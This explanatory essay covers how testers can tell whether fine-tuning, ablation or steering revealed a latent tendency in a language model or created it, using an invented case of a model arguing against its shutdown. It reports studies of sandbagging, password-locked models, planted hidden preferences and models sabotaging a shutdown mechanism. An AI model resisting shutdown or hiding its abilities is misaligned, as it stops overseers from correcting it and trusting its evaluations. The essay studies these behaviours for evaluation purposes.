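The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small adapter. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so every figure is an upper bound.

A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the pretrained Olmo3 32B to 72.2 percent on GSM8K. None of the pretrained models in the study scored above 29.6 percent without help. Raising the same model to 78.4 percent took a program of about 1.2 million bits, 275 times as long. SmolLM3, a smaller model, kept improving until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. A tester satisfied with 72 percent would say the maths was latent, but might conclude that the training had to teach it if the target were a few points higher.

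Post-training also affects how long a program must be to bring out a behaviour. In models that had already been post-trained, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference, although the developers had included training data for these same tests. If a short program is enough to bring out a behaviour in a released model, the reason may therefore be the developer's post-training rather than pretraining.

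The bits also have to be counted across the whole task. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a small model improves its answer to a problem by asking a more capable model yes/no questions. With at most ten replies of one bit each, it recovers 23 to 72 percent of the performance gap between them on easier benchmarks. The small model needs new replies for every problem, so 1,000 problems could take 10,000 bits. Those bits also come from the other model's knowledge, which makes this closer to getting hints in an exam than to recovering something forgotten.

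### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model absorbs from its training examples. Their measure starts from the probability p that the model gives to the right answer. The cost of that answer, which is also the model's loss on the example, is −log₂ p bits. An answer with a probability of 50 percent costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 93 percent costs about 0.1 bits. Excess description length (EDL) is then

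EDL = Σ (loss on each example just before the model trains on it) − n × (final test loss)

where n is the number of examples and the final test loss is the finished model's average cost on new examples of the same kind.

They explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers. She sends them one at a time, in a code that uses fewer bits for answers to which the model already assigns a high probability, and both train their copies on each answer before she sends the next. The sum in the formula is the total number of bits she sends. The term after the minus sign is the number of bits she would need to send the same number of new answers with the finished model. The difference is the useful information the model has absorbed.

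Suppose a model trains on four examples, with losses of 1.0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 bits, and its final test loss is 0.1 bits. Its EDL is 1.5 − 4 × 0.1, or 1.1 bits. A slower model needs forty examples, and its loss falls evenly from 1.0 to 0.1 bits, averaging 0.55. Its losses sum to 22 bits, so its EDL is 22 − 40 × 0.1, or 18 bits. The slower model absorbed about 16 times as much information, but comparing the two models only before and after training would not reveal this, because both start at 1.0 bits and finish at 0.1.

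The amount absorbed per example also changes differently in the two models. If the quick model trains on 36 more examples at 0.1 bits each, its EDL stays at 1.1 bits, so the amount per example falls from 0.28 bits to 0.03. If the slow model had stopped after 20 examples, when its loss was about 0.56 bits per example, it would have absorbed 4.4 bits, or 0.22 per example. After all 40, it has absorbed 0.45 per example. Donoway and colleagues regard a steady fall as typical of elicitation and a period of increase as typical of teaching.

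Two controls support this interpretation. When the researchers shuffled the answers, EDL fell to nearly zero, so it doesn't simply measure the amount of training. They also taught some models a relevant skill in advance, such as multiplication in a different notation. A task that had previously looked like teaching then looked like elicitation, and it required roughly 10 to 100 times less information. *Bits That Count* reports the same contrast across several model families and kinds of task, and finds that a few bits in a single example can sometimes elicit much of a model's performance.

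EDL depends on the training method, however. With a lower learning rate, which makes each example change the weights less, the quick model could take forty examples to learn what it had learned in four, and its skill would look newly taught. The first few examples may also teach the model mainly how to format its answers, which can make EDL per example fall even when the skill is new. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. Their analysis covers supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning.

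### What a model can reach

Another way to decide whether a behaviour was already there is to ask how often the original model would produce it. A nonzero probability is not enough, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, including eloquent arguments for and against shutdown and the full text of a novel that nobody has written. By that standard, every behaviour was already there, and no experiment could show otherwise.

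Li and Liu (2026) propose a stricter standard in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. They define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can practically produce on a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Training counts as elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more frequent, and as creation if it adds new behaviours to the set.

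Suppose a model shows a behaviour in 1 of every 10,000 answers. The probability of seeing it at least once in 30,000 independent answers is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.95

so a tester who can afford 30,000 answers will very probably find it. The behaviour is in what Li and Liu call the tail, which is rare but reachable. A behaviour with a probability of one in a trillion is possible in the same strict sense, but the tester would need about three trillion answers.

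Training can quickly make a tail behaviour common. In much reinforcement learning, the developer rewards some answers but also penalises the model for moving too far from its original probabilities. If β is the strength of this penalty, the best solution satisfies

log(new odds) = log(old odds) + (difference in reward) / β

where the odds compare the rare behaviour with its usual alternative. Odds of 1 to 9,999 become roughly even if training multiplies them by 10,000, which happens when the last term reaches about 9.2. Someone who had looked at only a few hundred answers before and after would think that the behaviour had come from nowhere.

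Some behaviours lie behind what Li and Liu call barriers, because the model can reach them only through a series of unlikely steps. If a plan needs ten steps and the model takes each with a probability of one in ten, it will complete the plan about once in 10 billion attempts. Rewarding success alone won't help much, since the model almost never succeeds. A developer would have to change how the model generates its attempts, for example by rewarding useful intermediate steps or letting it search through many partial plans. A successful attempt to prevent a shutdown might require such a series of steps, but a single speech against being switched off probably doesn't.

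Li and Liu acknowledge that there is no unique way to measure accessible support, because it depends on the budget. This is a problem for safety tests because users collectively have a much larger budget than testers. In the invented case, an original model that argued against shutdown once in 10,000 conversations would probably not have done so in the tester's 1,000, but a million users who each raised the subject once would see about 100 instances.

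### Goals are cheap to specify

Li and Liu's distinction is about capabilities and works poorly for propensities. If a model solves a difficult problem once in 10,000 attempts, and the solution is too complicated to be a lucky guess, the model has at least some ability to solve it. Training that makes the solution frequent makes an existing ability reliable. With a propensity, the frequency is what we want to know. A model that argues against shutdown in half of its conversations has a very different propensity from one that does so once in 10,000. Training that turned the second model into the first would create nearly all of the propensity, yet it would count as elicitation on Li and Liu's definition because the model could already produce the behaviour.

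The information measures have a similar problem. Donoway and colleagues use the question "What is 2 + 2?" to explain why elicitation needs so little information. A model might respond with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", depending on how it interprets the task. It can already produce all three, so one example may be enough to show which kind of answer the tester wants. More generally, choosing one of m equally likely possibilities takes log₂ m bits, or 10 bits when there are 1,024.

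The same arithmetic applies to goals. Pretraining gives a model a good understanding of misers, martyrs, loyal servants and machines that refuse to be switched off. If it can represent 1,024 such characters, all equally likely, a trainer can pick out any one of them with 10 bits. If needing only 10 bits showed that the model already had the chosen character's goals, it would also show that the model had the goals of the other 1,023, many of which contradict each other.

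When a little training produces a skill, that is good evidence that the model already had most of the skill, because specifying a skill takes a lot of information. Specifying a goal may take very little if the model already understands it. So when a little training produces a goal, this shows that the model already understood the goal, but not that it was already inclined to pursue it.

Suppose that the original model in the invented case argued against shutdown in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. To reach 6 percent, the fine-tuning had to multiply the odds by about 640, a shift of about 9 bits. If each of the 500 compliant answers was 200 words long and carried only 1 bit of new information per word, the training data contained 100,000 bits. Most of those bits would concern the answers' wording and subject matter, but only a tiny share would need to concern what sort of assistant disregards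 its developer's rules. The data were therefore easily large enough to supply the tendency, though not to teach a model English or explain what a shutdown is.

EDL can't answer the question either. The tester could calculate it for the 500 answers, but the result would measure how much the model absorbed about complying with disallowed requests. None of the examples concerned shutdown, so the result wouldn't measure the tendency the tester cares about.

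The amount of training a behaviour needs gives some information about a model's propensities when a tester can compare it with a similar behaviour. Training must supply about 7 bits to raise a behaviour to even odds if the model already shows it 1 percent of the time, but about 30 bits if the model shows it once in a billion answers. If one goal takes much less training to instil than another that is just as simple and familiar, the original model may have leaned towards it. But that difference comes from the model's starting rate, which a tester can often estimate by sampling the original model without altering it.

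A tendency that takes a lot of training to bring out may still have been there beforehand. Greenblatt and colleagues found that the more training they used to lock a model, the harder it was to unlock. Similarly, if a developer trained a model very thoroughly to accept shutdown, an old tendency to resist it might take a lot of fine-tuning to bring back. A tester who considered only the amount of fine-tuning needed would wrongly conclude that it had created the tendency.

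### Traces of narrow training

If fine-tuning supplied a tendency, it may also have left signs of this inside the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such signs in 33 models that researchers had deliberately modified. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, some had become misaligned after training on bad advice, and others had learned to play a game in which they hinted at a secret word. One had acquired a love of cats from training only on sequences of numbers, which is a very clear case of an installed preference.

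Minder and colleagues ran the original and the modified version of each model on the same 10,000 passages of ordinary text, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They recorded the activity at each of the first five tokens (the short pieces into which a model divides text) and took the average difference at each position:

δ = average of (h in the modified model − h in the original)

They then used a standard technique to translate δ into words, which for the cat-loving model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also steered the modified models by adding δ to their activity. When they asked the steered cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to describe "a cozy cat coffee".

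As a test of how informative the traces were, an AI agent based on GPT-5 used them to try to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. With the traces and five prompts to test its guesses, the agent identified the broad purpose for 91 percent of the models. An agent without the traces did so for 39 percent, even with 50 prompts. Both agents did worse on the details, with the first earning one of the two highest grades for only 30 percent of the models and the second for 1 percent.

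The likely cause is overfitting. When every training example concerns baking, a model can reduce its errors by favouring baking-related words whatever the context. Removing the difference direction made the modified models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, as this explanation implies. It also improved predictions of ordinary text in two of the three models examined this way.

Such a lean can make a tendency look broader than it is. In a model trained on risky financial advice, the trace included "stocks" and "investments" even though the passages were not about finance, and the agent noticed that the model also recommended extreme risks in other areas. Some of that behaviour may come from the training content carrying over into other subjects, without a general change of character. The 500 compliant answers in the invented case also share a theme, so they could leave a similar lean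 that affects conversations about shutdown.

A trace is direct evidence that training added something, but training may also add something without leaving a trace. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, although it changes a model's behaviour enormously. When they mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training, but two of the three models they tested this way still learned the false facts fairly well.

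These findings are a reason for caution when testing a method for detecting hidden tendencies on deliberately modified models. Narrow fine-tuning is a convenient way to plant a tendency, but it leaves far stronger traces in the model than ordinary training does. A method that finds every planted tendency may be detecting those traces, and could then miss tendencies that a model acquired gradually from varied data.

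Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when planting a tendency, and checking that the tendency survives. It doesn't always survive. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding one-tenth as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data removed the readable trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

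## Which checks separate a revealed tendency from an installed one?

Anyone who claims that an intervention revealed a tendency has to rule out three other explanations. The intervention may have been a fink that created the tendency, the behaviour may come from a mimic such as general contrariness, or any alteration of the same size might have had the same side effect. The table lists eight checks that help rule them out.

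| Check | What the tester does | What a good result counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier trace | Looks for the tendency in the unaltered model | A fink |
| Sham intervention | Makes an equally large change without the active content | A side effect |
| Known negative | Alters a model known to lack the tendency in the same way | A fink or a side effect |
| Known positive | Alters a model known to have the tendency in the same way | A test that can't detect anything |
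| Dose and specificity | Varies the strength and measures neighbouring behaviours | A side effect or a mimic |
| Training content | Works out what the examples could have taught | A fink |
| Unlike methods | Tries interventions that have little in common | A side effect of one method |
| Prediction | Forecasts what the unaltered model will do in new conditions | A fink or a mimic |

### A trace before the intervention

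One check is to test the model's shipped weights before the intervention. If the tendency already appears there, however rarely, the intervention did not create it from nothing.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (ICML 2026) tests a claim of this kind about an ability. The hypothesis is that language models already have some internal structure for judging whether they know an answer, and that later training connects it to what they report and decide. If so, a model's stated confidence should partly match its real uncertainty before any training on the task. Training in one format should also improve performance in another, the relevant information should become easier to read from the model's activity, and interventions on particular directions in that activity should change the confidence the model reports.

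Only the prediction about confidence before training concerns the original model. To test it, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B how confident it was and separately measured how it spread probability over the answer options. A model that gives one option 95 percent is much less uncertain than one that gives each of four options 25 percent. The pretrained model's stated confidence already matched this spread better than chance, and both instruction tuning and fine-tuning improved the match. The other three results could also have occurred if fine-tuning had built most of the ability.

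For example, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a game in which it chose whether to answer a question or delegate it, and its stated confidence improved too. Both improvements might come from one existing ability, or the fine-tuning might have created a new one general enough for both tasks. Such transfer isn't automatic. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), training models to express uncertainty carried over to new subjects, but less readily to other ways of judging their own answers. Training on several such tasks at once partly solved this.

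A trace of the behavior from before the intervention can mislead when the claim is about a propensity, because the intervention may still have created most of the final rate. A trace inside the model is even weaker evidence, since it may be only a representation. Nadaf found persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning, so they can't be a by-product of it, but the original model gave no misaligned answers without steering.

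### Sham interventions and comparison models

A sham intervention tests for side effects, as the random directions did in the ablation studies. For fine-tuning, the sham should match the real training in the number and length of examples and the training settings. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) explains that matching the number of passes through the data isn't enough, because a larger data set then gives the model more training steps, and any difference could come from either the steps or the content. The researchers also recommend repeating each run, because the same training gives different results with different random seeds.

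However, *DataShield* (2026) confirms that harmless data can also weaken refusals, so sham fine-tuning on cooking answers could remove some refusals. Subtracting the sham result would then remove part of the effect the tester wanted to measure, so the tester also needs to count refusals in the sham version.

The choice of measurement can also change how much of an effect the sham reproduces, and so how much of it looks like a side effect. Nadaf fine-tuned one copy of a model on bad data from four subject areas and another on an equal amount of harmless data, also from four areas. The harmless data raised the log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers 90 percent as much as the bad data did. But when the copies wrote their own answers, 26.9 percent were misaligned after training on the bad data and 1.0 percent after training on the harmless data.

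A sham can't detect false positives caused by the active ingredient. Cardiologists found such false positives by giving ajmaline to healthy volunteers. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team password-locked some models on certain tests and mixed them with benign models, some of which had distracting habits such as using too many double negatives. A second team then tried to identify the underperforming models.

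Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test restored every locked model's full performance on that test. It also raised a benign model's score on difficult science questions by 10 percentage points, and the testers wrongly kept suspecting that model. An ordinary Llama model, which they knew was hiding nothing, gained 10 points on a reasoning test, and gained just as much when the example came from a programming test. Even with fine-tuning, the testers classified only two of the five models correctly.

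After the game, Taylor and colleagues added random noise to the locked models' weights. The best noisy version scored 9 percent above the baseline on average in tests where the lock was active, and 4 percent above it where the models were already performing well. We should expect some gain in both cases, because picking the best of several noisy versions favours lucky ones.

Testing a method on a model known to have a tendency shows whether the method can bring it out, and sometimes how much the method adds. One password-locked model scored 13 points higher on a cybersecurity test when given the password, but fine-tuning raised its score by 36 points, so the fine-tuning apparently did more than undo the lock. A tester without the password could not have known this and would probably have attributed the whole gain to hidden ability.

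Planted tendencies are imperfect stand-ins for natural ones, partly because planting them leaves the strong traces that *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes. Taylor and colleagues add that a model locked on purpose may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms because of goals it acquired in training.

### Dose and content

A tester can record how much training or steering it takes to produce a behaviour, just as cardiologists record how many extra beats it takes to induce an arrhythmia. In Nadaf's steering experiment, misaligned answers became more common with each increase in steering strength, while steering in a random direction had no effect at any strength, so general disturbance is unlikely to explain the misaligned answers.

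But a response that rises with steering strength doesn't show that the behaviour was latent. Steering a model to refuse questions about yoga would presumably also work better at higher strengths. When Nadaf increased the strength further, the measured rate of misaligned answers fell because few answers were coherent, although 87 percent of the coherent ones were misaligned. Reporting only one of those two figures would give a misleading picture of the effect of very high strengths.

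To check specificity, a tester can ask the altered model to cancel a picnic or close a bank account. If it objects about as often as it objects to shutdown, it has become generally contrary. This check works only if the tester thinks of the right neighbouring behaviours. A general exam is a poor substitute because scores barely moved when ablation destroyed some models' ability to recognise prefilled answers.

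The training examples may also have supplied the behaviour. Reading them helps but isn't enough, because a model can acquire a preference for cats from number sequences generated by another model with that preference. A better check is to keep the answers the same and change what they imply about the assistant. The educational version of the insecure-code dataset did this by having users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class.

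Nadaf tried a version of this by adding text that made the bad examples unsurprising, so that they implied less about the speaker's character. This weakened the push towards misaligned answers in the first step of training. Scrambled text of the same length had about a tenth of the effect. Nadaf did not test whether the difference lasted to the end of training. Even if it did last, the model might have learned to misbehave only when a prompt resembled the added text.

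### Unlike methods and new conditions

If refusals were hiding a tendency, every effective way of reducing refusals should bring it out, including fine-tuning, ablation and jailbreaks. Agreement between these methods helps rule out a side effect of just one of them. But methods that look different may share a side effect. For example, the drugs ajmaline and procainamide could both give a false positive because they both block sodium channels.

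Steering and refusal ablation may not be independent checks. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes earlier work in which a steering vector's similarity to the refusal direction predicted how much it weakened a model's safety. A tester who steers one copy of a model for an unrelated purpose and ablates refusal in another might therefore see the same new behaviour in both because both interventions disturbed the same direction. A jailbreak is more independent because it doesn't change the weights, though its wording may suggest the behaviour.

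The most direct check is to predict what the shipped model will do. Voudouris and colleagues point out that a well-measured disposition should allow predictions beyond the conditions already tested. If an altered model reveals something about the shipped one, the pattern of its behaviour should help predict which ordinary prompts will make the shipped model behave the same way. The tester should write the prediction down before testing it, because someone who tries enough prompts will eventually find one that produces the behaviour. The prediction should also be one that doesn't follow from the rival explanations.

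### Persistence and reversal

Testers may also check whether a behaviour persists through further training or disappears when they reverse the intervention. The table omits both checks because either kind of tendency can persist or disappear. A latent tendency might persist because pretraining established it firmly, and an installed one might persist because fine-tuning did so.

A tester can train the altered model to refuse again. If the model then stops arguing against shutdown, the training may have either hidden an existing tendency again or suppressed a new one. If it keeps arguing, it is less likely that the original refusals were hiding the tendency, because the restored refusals should hide it again. But the new training may have failed to hide it because it was narrower than the developer's original training.

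A tendency may also survive after the behaviour disappears. Nadaf edited a model's weights to remove the persona directions, then steered the edited model towards the persona. It began to favour misaligned answers at the same steering strength as before the edit. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again, about 97 percent of what they captured lay in the subspace the edit had targeted. Nadaf concludes that anyone who claims to have removed a disposition should test whether they have only suppressed it.

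Interventions that sound alike can have opposite effects. In Nadaf's experiment, projecting the persona out during harmful fine-tuning prevented misalignment. But when Drake and Eberstadt, whose work Nadaf discusses, steered a smaller model away from the persona during fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers rose from 24 to 51 percent. They did only one training run per condition, but the result is a reason not to read much into whether an attempted reversal works.

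### How much evidence a claim needs

Critics argue that research on AI misbehaviour often lacks controls like these. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. Early reports relied on striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee that signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs.

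Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a more technical criticism of studies that describe AI failures in human terms, such as deception or self-preservation. In one supporting experiment, they fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 examples of unpopular but harmless tastes in subjects such as art and music, and another on 200 harmless answers with a scatological theme, such as facts about manure. Of the two copies' coherent answers, 5.9 and 4.5 percent respectively were misaligned, comparable to the 4.0 percent other researchers had found after training on malicious code.

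Without a reported rate for the unaltered model, it isn't clear how much of this the training caused. A study that finds a few percent of misaligned answers after harmful training can't show that the harmful content caused them without this kind of comparison.

The count can be unreliable. Researchers usually have a language model judge the answers, and when Gupta and colleagues rescored identical answers with different judges and scoring rules, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. For a model trained on legal data, the rate was 27 or 42 percent depending on whether a score of exactly 30 out of 100 counted as misaligned. In the shutdown case, someone also has to decide what counts as an argument. The tester should apply the same rule to every version of the model and hide from the judge which version wrote each transcript.

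Evidence from inside a model has similar problems. Gupta and colleagues tested two published deception probes on openly false text, including sarcasm and an actor's lines. In several settings, the probes classified 87 to 100 percent of the honest examples as deceptive. A probe that finds "resistance to shutdown" in an unaltered model might likewise be responding to the topic of shutdown.

Gupta and colleagues propose that researchers state which of three kinds of evidence they have. Behavioural evidence shows how often a behaviour occurs under a particular test. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour has a harmful effect in realistic use. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour occurs, and requires both interventions and tests of other explanations. Researchers don't have to gather these in order, since the evidence they need depends on what they claim.

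Someone who claims only that a fine-tuned model argues against shutdown in 6 percent of conversations needs behavioural evidence. Someone who claims that other people could produce such a model needs a recipe that works repeatedly, even if a sham intervention would work too. The claim that the shipped model already had the tendency is causal, and most of the eight checks bear on it. A causal claim also has to specify the model, because researchers could identify the exact direction that causes the behaviour in the fine-tuned version and still know very little about the shipped one.

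One reply to this criticism is that waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous. Tobacco and fossil fuel regulation came late partly because opponents kept asking for more research. Gupta and colleagues accept that behavioural evidence can justify monitoring and further investigation, but they object to describing uncertain findings as settled. In response to defenders of exploratory research, they ask only that researchers label it as exploratory. They also accept words like "deception" as long as each study defines which behaviours it counts under the term.

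A more practical objection from researchers who work on misalignment is that calibrating several judges takes time and may add little to a first paper that reports a large effect. They also worry that long checklists will encourage researchers to run checks just for show. The objection is fair for a change from 0 to 60 in 1,000, which most reasonable judges would detect, but it is much less persuasive when later studies use the same judge to compare rates of 45 and 60 in 1,000.

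Controls also matter less to a tester trying to refute a claim that a model never does something, because one counterexample is enough. But the counterexample has to come from the model the claim is about, so a transcript from a fine-tuned copy doesn't refute a developer's claim about the shipped version.

### The shutdown case

In the invented case, the shipped model produced no arguments against shutdown in 1,000 conversations, so its true rate is probably below about 0.3 percent. After fine-tuning, it produced 60 in 1,000 conversations.

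Suppose the tester now fine-tunes another copy on 500 answers about cooking, matched for length and training steps, and this sham version argues against shutdown in 45 of 1,000 conversations. It still refuses 95 of the 100 disallowed requests, so lost refusals are unlikely to explain many of the 45. Fine-tuning itself would then account for three quarters of the effect, and only 15 of the 60 conversations would be linked to removing refusals.

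Chance could account for those 15. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two versions is

(0.060 − 0.045) ± 1.96 × √(0.060 × 0.940 / 1,000 + 0.045 × 0.955 / 1,000)

or about −0.5 to 3.5 percentage points, which includes zero. If the true difference is 1.5 points, the tester would need about 3,500 conversations with each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

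Longer tests don't reduce the variation between training runs, though. Five real runs with different random seeds might give 31, 48, 60, 72 and 89 arguments, and five sham runs might give 22, 35, 45, 54 and 69. The averages are still 60 and 45, but the two sets overlap so much that only more runs could establish a difference.

Training could have installed the tendency even if the difference is reliable. The compliant answers removed the refusals, but they also showed an assistant disregarding its developer's rules. To separate these effects, the tester could train a third copy on the same answers with a system prompt in which the developer permits them, then test it without that prompt. If this copy also refuses almost nothing but argues against shutdown only at the sham rate, losing the refusals made little difference, and the first copy's extra arguments probably came from what the examples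 implied about the developer. If the third copy argues as often as the first, the mask explanation is more plausible.

The tester could use comparison models to find out how much weight a positive result deserves. They could plant a hidden tendency to resist shutdown in 20 models, leave it out of 20 others, and fine-tune all 40 on the compliant answers. Suppose 18 of the planted models and 6 of the others then each argue against shutdown in at least 50 of 1,000 conversations. This result is three times as likely in a model with the tendency as in one without it. If the tester had given the shipped model a 20 percent chance of having the tendency, a positive result would raise the odds from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 percent.

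A prediction about the shipped model could be more decisive. Suppose 40 of the altered model's 60 arguments came from 100 conversations in which the shutdown would interrupt unfinished work, a rate of 40 percent, compared with about 2 percent in the rest. If refusals block 95 percent of the arguments in the shipped model, it should argue against shutdown in 2 percent of conversations where unfinished work would be interrupted, or about 20 times in 1,000 new ones. The chance of seeing none would then be less than two in a billion, so a count of zero would refute this version of the mask explanation.

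A count near 20 would be good evidence that the shipped model already tended to produce such arguments, but the arguments might only mimic self-preservation. Gupta and colleagues describe reports that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when told to allow it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. The tester could therefore repeat the conversations while promising that someone else will complete the work. If the arguments stop, the model was probably objecting to the interruption of its work.

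### When nothing appears

If the fine-tuned model never argues against shutdown, the shipped model may lack the tendency, or the fine-tuning may have failed to bring it out. Taylor and colleagues observed such a failure when they trained their models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, but the locked models' test scores did not improve, and most got worse. Something other than refusals was hiding the models' ability. Separate training to accept human oversight could similarly hide a tendency to resist shutdown, and fine-tuning on 500 compliant answers might leave the effects of that training intact.

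A method can also work on one kind of task and fail on another. In *The Elicitation Game*, prompting and steering brought out hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions but not on programming tasks, where models locked by a new technique were especially resistant. Greenblatt and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often recovered a locked ability without good demonstrations, but less reliably than demonstrations did.

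The researchers recognised these failures because they had hidden the abilities themselves. A tester who gets a negative result from a shipped model doesn't know whether the tendency is there, and so needs to know how often the method misses one. With the 40 comparison models above, the fine-tuning missed 2 of the 20 planted tendencies and correctly found nothing in 14 of the 20 other models. A negative result would then lower the probability that the shipped model has the tendency from 20 percent to about 3 percent. If the fine-tuning had brought out only 8 of the 20 planted tendencies, the same result would lower the probability only to about 18 percent. If natural tendencies are harder to bring out than planted ones, a negative result would lower the probability even less.
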